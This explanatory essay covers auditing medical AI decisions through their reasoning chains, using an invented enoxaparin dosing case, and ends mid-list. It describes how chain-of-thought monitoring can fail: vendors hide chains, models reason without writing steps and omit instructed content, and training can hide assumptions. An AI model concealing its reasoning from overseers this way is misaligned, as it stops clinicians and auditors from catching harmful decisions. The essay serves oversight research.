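# Auditing AI decisions through their reasoning steps, in medicine and other high-stakes work

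## What a reasoning chain is and what auditing one requires

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. These steps are called the reasoning chain, or chain of thought. When asked which dose of a drug suits a patient, the model might write out the patient's details, a formula, a calculation and perhaps a change of approach partway through. The chain is often much longer than the answer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models already summarise health records, draft clinical notes, talk with patients and support early decisions. A bad step in any of these tasks can affect a patient. Because the steps are in plain words, reading them seems like an obvious way to catch a mistake or a bad ethical assumption before anyone acts on it.

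AI safety researchers have made a similar case for AI in general. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, recommends investing in reading chains, but concedes that the method "allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed". The paper focuses mainly on detecting intent to misbehave, while hospitals also need to catch unintended errors. If a model gets a patient's weight wrong, its chain will contain no telltale phrase, only a wrong number among correct ones.

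### From question to chain to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. So once "clearance is 34" is in the chain, that figure is part of the input for everything the model writes next, including the answer.

A reasoning chain is ordinary text. *What Is Reasoning*, a technical blog post, illustrates this with GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model emits a marker that opens an "analysis" channel and writes its reasoning there, then emits another marker and writes its answer in a "final" channel. A small program uses the markers to send the two texts to different places. Only the model's training keeps the reasoning out of the answer, and the post describes models that mix the two.

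Ren and colleagues describe how medical models acquire this habit. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate worked examples, some from doctors but more often from a stronger model. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes repeated attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Some developers reward safety and coherent reasoning as well as accuracy. Others reward only a correct final answer. AlphaMed was trained this way on multiple-choice clinical questions, and reasoning that looks medically sensible emerged anyway. The difference matters to an auditor because, when the reward covers only the answer, nobody checks the steps during reinforcement learning, and a bad step that tends to come before right answers can survive.

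A person who asks to see a model's "reasoning" may get any of three texts. The raw chain is the chain as the model wrote it, before anyone shortens or edits it. A reasoning summary is a shorter text, usually written by another model, that a vendor shows in place of the raw chain; many vendors withhold the raw chain. A displayed explanation is the step-by-step reasons that the model writes for the reader as part of its answer, and it need not match the raw chain. People often confuse the three, and much medical research on "reasoning" concerns displayed explanations. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) scores only the reasoning observable in a response and does not treat it as evidence of the process inside the model.

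### Outcome audit and process audit

An outcome audit checks only whether the final answers are right. A process audit checks the steps that lead to them.

Outcome audits are easy to run because exams come with answer keys. Since patients receive the answer and not the reasoning, a system that is right for 99 of every 100 test patients has earned some trust whatever its chains look like, provided the test patients resemble future ones. If it reached a right answer for a wrong reason, it may fail on the next patient, for whom the wrong reason and the right one may lead to different answers. There is some evidence that test patients and real ones differ in ways that matter. On a benchmark that Ren and colleagues built from real hospital data, models did markedly worse than their exam scores would suggest. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026)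 also warns that a benchmark built around exam accuracy may rank models in the wrong order for clinical work.

Medical schools already grade students on process. In an Objective Structured Clinical Examination, examiners score several aspects of how a student handles a case. *ClinDEF* (2025), a test of AI diagnosis, takes a similar approach to scoring how a model gathers information and revises its hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues want a correct answer with invalid reasoning to score poorly. They look for step validity, meaning that a step is factually correct and follows from the patient's data and the earlier steps. A step passes if it is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point; it need not follow with logical certainty, which is rarely possible in diagnosis. They score completeness separately, to catch omissions of any fact, step or consideration the decision needed.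 This standard is less exact than an answer key, and nobody has yet tested whether two raters using the rubric would agree.

How much does an outcome audit miss? Medical calculation is a good place to look, because there the steps have definite right answers. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, took MedCalc-Bench, a set of about a thousand patient descriptions that each call for a standard clinical calculation, removed 108 faulty cases and changed the marking. The original benchmark accepts any final number within 5% of the right one. Wang and colleagues had a second language model mark four things separately: the formula (F), the values extracted from the patient's notes (E), the calculation (C) and the final answer (A). A case counts as correct only if all four pass:

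correct = F and E and C and A

Under this rule the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that 19-point drop may come from answers that were slightly off rather than from right answers with bad reasoning, because the new marking also replaced the 5% margin with a much tighter one. But the researchers also document a case in which the model reached the correct final value through several invented intermediate steps, and no check of final answers, however strict, would have caught it.

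### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia and can barely leave her bed, which puts her at risk of a blood clot. She weighs 50 kg, and her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is 1.6 mg/dL. Her doctors want to prevent a clot with injections of enoxaparin, a blood thinner. The kidneys also clear enoxaparin, so when they work badly the drug builds up and the risk of bleeding rises.

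The standard preventive dose for a patient like her is 40 mg once a day, according to CMS's *Enoxaparin*, a dosing table from the US agency that runs Medicare. The manufacturer's label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection* (2026), lowers this to 30 mg once a day if her creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. If it is between 30 and 50 mL/min, the label recommends frequent observation for signs of bleeding but no dose reduction.

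Doctors commonly estimate clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which the University of Washington's *Creatinine Clearance (CrCl) Calculator* gives as:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 if female / (72 × creatinine)

For this patient that is (140 − 82) × 50 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.6) = 21 mL/min, and she should get 30 mg. Now suppose a reasoning model produces this chain, also invented:

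> Woman, 82, weight 80 kg, creatinine 1.6. Clearance = 58 × 80 × 0.85 / 115.2 = 34 mL/min. Above 30, so no dose reduction: enoxaparin 40 mg once daily. At her age comfort matters more than survival, so if she deteriorates, do not refer to intensive care.

The first fault is the wrong weight, which inflates the clearance by 60% and puts it above the threshold, so she gets a third more of the drug than the label recommends. The second is that nobody asked her whether comfort matters more to her than survival.

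An outcome audit with the right dose on file would catch the incorrect 40 mg dose, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a misread weight, a wrong formula or a forgotten threshold. It also catches the error only because this patient's clearance is near the threshold. If the same woman had a creatinine of 0.9, her true clearance would be 38, and the chain with the wrong weight would calculate 61. Both figures are above 30, so 40 mg would be the correct dose and the system would pass the outcome audit despite misreading the chart.

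A process audit would catch the wrong weight in both versions, provided that the auditor checks the chain against the chart. The chain alone gives no sign of the error, because the formula, arithmetic and threshold are all right and the dose follows from them. Wang and colleagues classify this kind of error as "incorrect variable extraction", and it seems hard to fix. When they gave one small model the correct formulas and had computer code do the calculations, arithmetic errors fell by 83% but extraction errors fell by only 21%.

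The assumption about comfort is different because no answer key exists for it. The right recommendation depends on what she wants. If she does prefer comfort to intensive care, the recommendation matches her wishes by luck, and an outcome audit would find no error. A process auditor can object whatever she prefers, since nothing in the record supports the step. A rule in the rubric by Jiang and colleagues applies here: "A plausible but undocumented patient-specific finding remains an unsupported claim." Still, an auditor who checks only the medical facts could miss the assumption because it doesn't look like a medical fact.

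Even the more straightforward half of the example is open to dispute. ClinCalc's *Creatinine Clearance Calculator* describes Cockcroft-Gault as the method still used for kidney dosing of most drugs on the market, whereas the National Kidney Foundation advises against using it for dosing and prefers newer equations. Cockcroft-Gault is a reasonable choice here because the enoxaparin label states its threshold as a creatinine clearance, but an auditor has to settle such questions before marking a step wrong.

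### Who does the checking

An overseer is anyone who checks the system. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after an incident. In medicine, different people do these jobs, and they have very different information to work with.

Only the treating clinician can stop this injection for this patient. She has the chart and can ask the woman what she wants, but she also has other patients waiting, and the software may show her only a summary or a displayed explanation. A hospital safety team can later compare patients' weights in several hundred logged chains with the weights in their charts and discover that the system keeps picking up the wrong field, which no single clinician would be likely to see. That helps future patients, if the hospital kept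 the logs. Before approval, a regulator can demand evidence, set conditions or refuse the product, but it judges the product on test cases, without seeing this patient.

The developer has the raw chains and can retrain the model. While the model is in use, the developer can also check chains at a scale nobody else can manage, because an AI can do the checking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI system reviews another's actions and reasoning text. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the chain did far better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and outputs. But the developer will often lack the patient's chart, and without it would have no reason to question the 80 kg figure.

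All these people depend on monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The reasoning chain is part of that evidence.

### The argument for auditing by reading

The case for catching errors by reading chains rests on five premises:

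1. The chain is available to the overseer.
2. Its steps can be checked.
3. It reflects what drove the answer.
4. The reader notices the fault.
5. There is time to act.

If all five hold, reading prevents the harm. Each can fail while the other four hold, so good news about one says little about the rest. For a rough sense of what this does to the total, suppose that each premise holds nine times in ten and that the failures are unrelated. All five then hold together about 59% of the time. (The numbers are made up, and real failures may well cluster.)

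In the invented patient's case, availability fails if the ward's software condenses the chain to "kidney function adequate, standard dose", because the summary omits the weight and an auditor can't see that it was wrong. Checkability fails if the chart holds two weights, 50 kg from this admission and 80 kg from an old record, and nobody can tell which is right. The remark about comfort is even harder to check if the patient is unconscious and has left no instructions.

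The premise about what drove the answer is the hardest to test from outside. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what drove the answer, and plausible if it looks convincing to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the chain had justified withholding intensive care by her frailty, with sensible references to her lungs and mobility, when the model would have recommended the same for anyone over 80. Every step could be valid and the audit would still miss the rule that decided her case. Experiments have found unfaithful chains, and the problem may grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing a chain and how far they can control what they write in one, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they scale.

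An unfaithful chain is still worth reading. If it gets the patient's weight wrong, that is a good reason to stop and recheck the dose, whether or not the weight affected the answer. But when a clinician finds nothing wrong in the reasoning and signs the order, she is inferring that the decision is sound too, and that inference depends on the chain being faithful.

She may also miss the fault even when it is on the page. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and fluent prose probably makes it worse. *CLExEval* (2026) progressively hid information from models and collected 5,600 expert annotations of the results. It found that explanations could stay persuasive even as the diagnoses lost precision. A tired reader who sees "weight 80 kg" in the middle of a competent paragraph has little reason to check it against the chart.

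An audit can come too late even when everything else goes well. If the nurse gives the injection at six and the safety team reads the chain at the end of the month, the team will find the wrong weight, trace it to its source and get it fixed, but the woman will already have had the wrong dose every day of her stay.

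## Reasoning that overseers cannot see

The clinician in the invented case could have read "weight 80 kg" because the example showed her the whole chain. Most large vendors' systems would not. The vendor may withhold the chain, another model may summarize it and leave out the incorrect number, or the model may never have written the step down. A contract or a law could in principle deal with withholding and summarizing, since the full text exists on somebody's computer, but it could not recover reasoning that was never written down.

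### What a hospital's software receives

A hospital that uses a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google normally reaches it through an API, which lets the hospital's software send a question and the patient's data to the vendor over the internet and receive a reply. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 all three companies had stopped sending the reasoning chain as readable text. They sent the answer, an encrypted block containing the chain, and sometimes a heavily condensed, readable summary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, returned a summary along with its encrypted block.

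In a long conversation, the model needs its earlier reasoning to carry on from. The vendors prefer not to store this reasoning, so the customer's software keeps it in an encrypted block and sends the block back with each new request. As a result, the words "weight 80 kg" could stay on the hospital's own server for years in a form that nobody at the hospital can read.

Vendors used to differ more than this. When OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024, ordinary users saw a summary of its hidden reasoning, but developers did not get even that, though they paid for every token of it. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a blog post from the Social Science Research Council, recounts this history. In June 2025 it still ranked Anthropic as the most open of the vendors because Anthropic showed the full chain of reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had also shown its raw chain,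 until Google replaced it with a summary that year. By July 2026 none of the three showed the full chain. A hospital that picked its vendor in early 2025 for the readable chains could have lost them without changing anything itself.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the exception. Whoever runs one gets every token it writes, including those in the "analysis" channel of GPT-OSS. The technology news site VentureBeat names DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as options for companies that want the full chain of reasoning, and says the choice is between a top-performing but opaque model and a more transparent one. DeepSeek also showed R1's whole chain to ordinary users, who liked it. A hospital that runs such a model itself keeps its patients' data in the building, but has to maintain the system. Even with an open model, the company that builds the ward's software can still show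 only a two-line summary and discard the rest.

### What a summary loses

Panfilov and colleagues found that hidden reasoning chains were more detailed than the vendors' own summaries of them. For an audit, it matters which details the summaries omit. A summary leaves out steps that look routine, such as copying a weight from a chart. Yet in calculation tests by Wang and colleagues, wrong values taken from the patient's notes were the hardest errors to remove. If a summary keeps ten of forty steps, chosen without regard to whether they are right, a single faulty step has a one in four chance of being included. If the summarising model tends to keep steps that seem interesting, a misread weight is even less likely to appear.

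Readers of a summary also have to take more on trust. Like readers of the raw chain, they must assume that the chain reflects what drove the answer, but they must also assume that the summary reflects the chain. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* says that outsiders have few tools for testing either assumption, and it's hard to see how they could build any without the original text. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to reasoning helped automated monitors far more with GPT-5, whose full chains METR had, than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which it had only summaries. This may be because summaries leave out useful information, or the monitors may simply have had less room to improve on Sonnet 4.5.

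When Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw chain of thought with summaries in 2025, users of its developer forum called the change a "massive regression", VentureBeat reports. One wrote that they could no longer "accurately diagnose any issues" without the raw chain. Another said they had to "guess" why the model had failed and got stuck in repetitive loops trying to fix it. Developers had also relied on the chains to adjust their instructions to agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks by themselves.

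These are complaints, not measurements, and nobody counted the bugs that were never found. Still, a hospital safety team investigating a run of wrong doses would have much the same job as those developers, because it would want to find the step where each dose went wrong.

### Why vendors hold the chain back

The commercial reason for hiding chains is to prevent copying. In a process called distillation, a company trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. The stronger model's chains are valuable training material because they contain the working as well as the result. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using its models this way to create R1. Better evidence about auditing probably won't persuade a vendor worried about copying to reveal its chains, because that worry is unrelated to whether chains are good evidence.

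Google publicly defended the switch to summaries on grounds of readability. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the model's thoughts in the Gemini app. He presented the summaries as a first step towards giving developers access to reasoning through the API, which they had not had before, and accepted that some uses require the raw text. His judgement seems fair for a phone app, but the share of users who read a record is a poor measure of its value, since hardly anyone reads a hospital's medication logs until a patient is harmed.

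Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, doubts that the raw text would help most people. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. His explanation for OpenAI's secrecy, which he calls cynical, is that people would have noticed how incoherent the chains were. He expects summaries to be easier to follow but questions how far they reflect what the model did. He compares them to the clean solution a teacher presents to the class after many false starts.

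This is a good argument against showing raw chains to a clinician between two patients, but a weaker one against keeping them. A program that checks every mention of a patient's weight in a chain against the chart can process 30 pages as easily as one.

Vendors also give two safety reasons for hiding the chain. First, a model may work through dangerous information before it refuses a request, so a reader of the chain would get what the refusal was meant to withhold. Chains can also include private data about users. Second, if anyone could read the chains, OpenAI would face pressure to train them to look acceptable. A model trained never to write down a bad thought might still act on one, so its chain would be less informative to OpenAI. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* lists this concern among OpenAI's main motives.

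The training argument is stronger than it first sounds, but it works only if someone who can spot the errors reads the hidden text. Developers usually can't spot medical errors because they don't have the patient's chart.

### Giving auditors the raw chain

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes "graduated transparency", which would let some people see more of a model's reasoning than others. DeepSeek, by contrast, showed everyone everything. Under the proposal, companies that use AI in critical applications would get full reasoning chains, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. A hospital would presumably qualify for the full chains. The proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves open who decides which applications are critical, how long anyone must keep the chains, and why vendors would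 agree.

Vendors could object that sharing the chains would again let rivals copy their models. Hospitals are not rivals, and contracts can forbid them to train models on the chains or pass them on. But a popular model might serve thousands of hospitals, and a rival could get the chains from a single careless or dishonest one. Regulators and accredited auditors are fewer and easier to hold to a contract, which is a reason to give them access first.

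The worry about training pressure is harder to answer, because it applies to auditors as much as to the public. If a model's reasoning included the sentence "At her age comfort matters more than survival", it would look terrible in an application for approval. The developer's easiest remedy is to train the model to stop writing such sentences, which could leave the assumption in place while removing the only visible sign of it. So a rule that gave auditors the chains would need a second rule against training the model to write chains that auditors will like. Outsiders would find the second rule difficult to enforce, since they don't see the training.

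A more modest arrangement would use the encrypted blocks. A hospital that logs them already holds an encrypted copy of each reasoning chain, and a vendor could agree to decrypt particular ones for investigators after a patient came to harm. This would reveal little to rivals. It would not help the clinician who has to decide about an injection at six o'clock, and it would work only if the vendor could still decrypt blocks that might be years old. As of July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, no vendor had described its encryption in detail, so a hospital cannot know how long its blocks will remain decryptable.

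### Why hard problems need written steps

Access to the raw chain is of little use if the decisive step isn't in it, so a system's monitorability depends largely on whether that step will appear there. AISI's definition covers all the available evidence, and it lists mistakes among the things monitoring should detect, alongside unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Monitoring should therefore catch a misread patient's weight as well as a deliberate scheme. OpenAI's definition centres on identifying particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Under either definition, monitorability depends partly on who is reading, since a chain full of drug abbreviations may be clear to a pharmacist but useless to the engineer on duty at the vendor.

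*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, gives the main reason to expect the important reasoning steps to appear in the text. It argues that the most serious harms an AI system could do, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would take elaborate planning. Planning requires working memory, a place to store intermediate results for use in later reasoning. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a long enough series of steps that each depend on the last has to pass through the written chain of thought.

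That last claim follows from how a transformer computes. The model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A layer can use what the layers below it have worked out, including their results for earlier tokens, but it can't use anything from the layers above. So a result that emerges at the top is too late to serve as the starting point for another full round of work, unless the model writes it down as a token. The token then enters at the bottom and the stack can build on it. If the stack has L layers and the model writes T tokens of reasoning, the longest possible series of dependent steps is roughly:

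without a chain: L

with a chain: L × T

If a model has 100 layers and writes a chain of 500 tokens (both numbers are invented), it performs 100 sequential steps to produce one token and 50,000 to produce the whole chain. Each step is one layer's computation, which may be much less than what a doctor would call a step in reasoning.

This argument about capacity covers only problems too long for the stack. Below that limit, a model may still write out its reasoning, but only because training gave it a tendency to do so. The position paper calls this tendency propensity and concedes that monitoring that relies on it is "not generally robust", though it can still catch things that would otherwise go unnoticed. How far an auditor can rely on written reasoning therefore depends heavily on where the limit lies.

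### How much models now do without writing

AISI has tried to measure the limit by having models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in September 2026, could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. None of the models AISI had tested before got beyond problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings.

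The 40-minute figure is imprecise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the same model on a broader set of tasks and estimated a likely value of 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, which makes its limit hard to measure. The paper also cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. About half an hour is a safer estimate than 40 minutes, and it is still several times the earlier figure.

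It also came sooner than researchers expected. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. They measure length by the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. At one doubling a year, going from 6 minutes to 40 should take log₂(40/6), or about 2.7 years. (This comparison is rough because AISI's problems differ from theirs.) The analysis of Astra mentions a forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 30 minutes within months of April 2026.

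Astra's gains were clearest on tasks that require steps in sequence, such as a look-up puzzle in which each answer gives the location of the next. These are the tasks that should need working memory. Astra shows that a series of steps can be much longer than many people assumed before it has to appear in the text. This doesn't refute the argument about transformers, which applied only to a "sufficiently long" series.

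OpenAI told Axios, for *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, that this was not intentional, and that the model's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, the testing document released with a new model, as reporting a decrease in monitorability on the company's standard evaluations. According to The Stack, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said AISI's independent review found that the model can solve much harder problems without showing its working and is better able to control what goes into the reasoning it does write.

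People disagree more about what follows. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that in about a year chain monitoring will no longer be able to do the job developers now use it for. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of its *Loss of Oversight* report from May 2026, judged that existing techniques largely worked well for the systems of the time but rested on foundations likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, wrote for AISI that many of those foundations were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. He also co-wrote the 2025 position paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. That paper asked developers to measure monitorability and report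 it, and an EU code of practice has since turned that request into a filing.

### What makes a model better at unwritten reasoning

The November 2026 study from OpenAI suggests that developers can only partly avoid building models like this. The researchers tracked unwritten reasoning and control over the chain through several stages of a model's development, and they describe both as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

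Reasoning without a chain improved as the base model's perplexity fell. The base model is what exists after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers want this number low because better prediction generally brings better performance on other tasks. The ability to reason silently comes with these improvements, so a developer can't easily limit it while pursuing a more capable base model.

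Developers have more choice over design. OpenAI found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. A model could, for instance, run each token through the same layers several times before writing anything, which would let it do more steps in sequence with no extra text to read. Some researchers are working on "latent reasoning" designs, which reason entirely in the model's internal state. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant. If they do, AISI expects one of the strongest current sources of oversight to disappear.

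The results on control over the chain bear more directly on medical models. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase this control. Developers of medical reasoning models commonly use both methods, as Ren and colleagues describe, but the effect may not carry over to smaller medical models.

AISI tested this kind of control by telling models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test covers only models under explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

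Such an instruction could be innocent in a hospital. A software supplier might tell the model not to speculate about a patient's prognosis in its reasoning, perhaps because patients can request their records. In the invented case, this could remove the sentence about comfort and survival but leave the recommendation against intensive care unchanged. The auditor would then see a recommendation with either no stated reason, which is at least suspicious, or a more respectable reason.

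A hospital might not notice any of these changes. AISI's May report identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and warned that some of the loss could go unseen because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved. If a model began to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, hospital staff would probably see only shorter, tidier chains, and a busy reader might take that for an improvement. It would be sensible for a hospital to test each new version on the same set of patient cases and check whether the chains still contain the weight, creatinine and clearance.

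### Medical questions that never needed the steps

The position paper's argument was about sophisticated plots, and most medical questions are nothing like that. If a clinician asks for the standard preventive dose of enoxaparin, the model only needs to recall "40 mg once daily", which it will have learned from the label and many other texts. It has no intermediate result to store. Any chain it writes is there out of habit, and models mostly keep their accuracy on medical questions when researchers remove the chain. An auditor who reads three careful paragraphs before the dose is therefore reading reasoning that the answer did not need to depend on.

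The dose for the woman of 82 takes more work. The model has to find her age, weight and creatinine, calculate the clearance, compare it with 30 and choose between two doses. A pharmacist with a calculator would need a minute or two, well under the 40 minutes AISI found for Astra and also under the 6 minutes for earlier models, although the comparison is loose because competition mathematics and reading a chart are different skills. So a capable model might misread her weight, do the calculation without writing it out, and write only "renal function adequate, enoxaparin 40 mg once daily". Even with full access to the raw chain, the hospital would not find the 80 kg in it, although no vendor had withheld anything and no summary had dropped a step.

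Written steps are more likely to matter in long cases. For example, if a patient with failing kidneys takes twelve medicines and is due for an operation, stopping one drug may change the safe dose of another, which in turn changes what the anaesthetist can use. A model that can't hold all of these interdependent steps internally has to write some of them down. These are also the cases that clinicians most need help checking. But nobody has measured how many steps a model can hold internally in clinical work, and the mathematics results suggest that the number rose a lot in 2026.

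A hospital can partly get around this problem by watching what the system does, which AISI calls action monitoring. AISI's experts disagreed about whether it will be enough to prevent harm. It might be enough for the injection, because a simple program could take the woman's weight from the chart, recalculate her clearance and block the 40 mg order without using the model's reasoning. A program could not check the assumption about intensive care this way, because there is no calculation to repeat, and a model can give little weight to an old woman's survival without working anything out first.

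## Checking whether each medical step is correct

Even if the hospital gets the raw chain for the 82-year-old woman, and "weight 80 kg" is in it, somebody still has to work out that this step is wrong and that the formula and arithmetic after it are right. Doctors and researchers have checked thousands of medical chains and explanations this way. Their results depend heavily on what the grader is looking for, and missing steps are much harder to catch than false ones.

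### Sound steps and right answers

Whether a step is correct depends on the facts, the patient's data and the earlier steps, not on the final answer, so either the steps or the answer can be wrong when the other is right. The table gives an example of each combination. Three come from *Medical reasoning in LLMs* by Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), a study of how the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 handled exam questions. The chain with the invented test result comes from *MedPRMBench* by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), a collection of medical reasoning chains with planted errors.

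| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps sound** | A pregnant woman has a bladder infection. The chain rules out a kidney infection, rejects an antibiotic that is unsafe in pregnancy and picks a safe one. | A three-week-old baby vomits bile. The chain settles on the correct cause, a pancreas that formed in the wrong place, but the model then outputs the letter of another option. |
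| **Steps unsound** | A chain invents a blood test result, relies on it in later steps and still names the right tumour. | A man's leg suddenly loses its blood supply. The chain skips the immediate blood thinner and goes straight to surgery. |

The baby's case is an imperfect example, because the physician who reviewed it thought the chain had also focused too much on a different diagnosis along the way. A variation on the invented enoxaparin case shows more clearly that comparing the chain with the chart can't reveal an error in the chart. If a nurse had typed 80 kg into the chart by mistake, every step about the dose would match the record, and the woman would still get too much of the drug.

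### What counts as one wrong step

In the original version of that case, the chain misreads the weight, calculates a clearance of 34, finds that this is above 30 and recommends 40 mg. This could count as one error or four. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a step as a factual error if at least one claim in it is incorrect or lacks support in established knowledge. Graders judge each step independently, so a step doesn't fail just because an earlier one did. Under that rule, the weight is clearly an error, but "above 30, so no dose reduction" is arguably fine. A stricter grader would also fail every later step, since none of them is true of this patient.

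Zheng and colleagues label every step in a chain of reasoning. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025), reviewers instead looked for the earliest point where the reasoning went wrong. These differences make error rates hard to compare across studies, even when the studies test the same model.

### How doctors grade, and how far they agree

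Some rubrics grade a whole piece of reasoning, and others grade each step separately. The best known of the first kind is R-IDEA, which medical educators designed for the notes that doctors write when they admit a patient. It gives up to four points for summarising the case, and up to two each for the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the discussion of alternatives. Six out of ten counts as high quality. With either kind of rubric, it is good practice to hide which model wrote the text, so that the model's reputation can't affect its grade.

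Two graders who mark most steps "correct" will often agree by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which discounts that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zheng and colleagues had physicians independently label 5,763 steps a second time. The labels matched 84.7% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 51% of the steps.

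Agreement can be higher when specialists sort errors into well-defined types. Kenaston and colleagues report kappas of 0.85 to 0.89. In *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, two eye doctors who classified reasoning errors reached 0.885.

The nephrologists in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* by Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) agreed far less. Four of them scored open-ended answers about difficult kidney cases, and their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.36. An ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between graders and noise. The 0.36 describes the average of all four graders. One grader is less reliable, as a standard formula shows, where r is the reliability of one grader and R that of the average of k graders:

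R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 4 and R = 0.36, r is about 0.12. (The formula also fits the results in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, where five doctors rating whole answers had an ICC of 0.379 together and 0.109 singly.) So a single nephrologist's score was a very poor guide to which answer was better. This may be partly because the answers were similar in quality, so that differences between graders accounted for most of the variation in scores. But doctors can also reasonably disagree about a treatment plan in a way they can't about a patient's weight. A hospital grading plans probably needs several graders for each one, while a single careful reader may be enough to check copied facts.

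### Three studies of where the steps fail

Yano and colleagues chose their nine cases from more than 100 published reports. Each case had three stages: the patient's complaint, the test results and the outcome of treatment. At each stage the models answered set questions, nine in all, ranging from summarising the problem to planning for a sudden decline. The nephrologists scored each answer 0 (incorrect), 1 (reasonable but suboptimal) or 2 (correct), without knowing which model had written it. This produced 324 scores per model.

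Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025. The models were best at summarising the case and updating the diagnosis once results arrived, and worst at listing possible diagnoses early on and planning treatment. For example, when a patient with kidney disease suddenly developed a rare bacterial infection, they didn't adapt their treatment plans adequately.

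With graders this inconsistent, the ranking of the top models deserves little weight. The models' weakness at early diagnosis is easier to believe, because each question's average pools 144 scores and other researchers have found the same weakness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a 2026 test of 21 leading models on 29 standard cases. Those models were also weakest at early diagnostic reasoning and tended to settle on one diagnosis too soon.

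Moëll and colleagues worked with R1's raw chains. They gave the model 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and it got 93 right. One of the authors, a physician, then reviewed the reasoning, with most attention to the seven failures. Besides the baby and the man with the leg, the model:

- treated the effect of a lung disease as its cause
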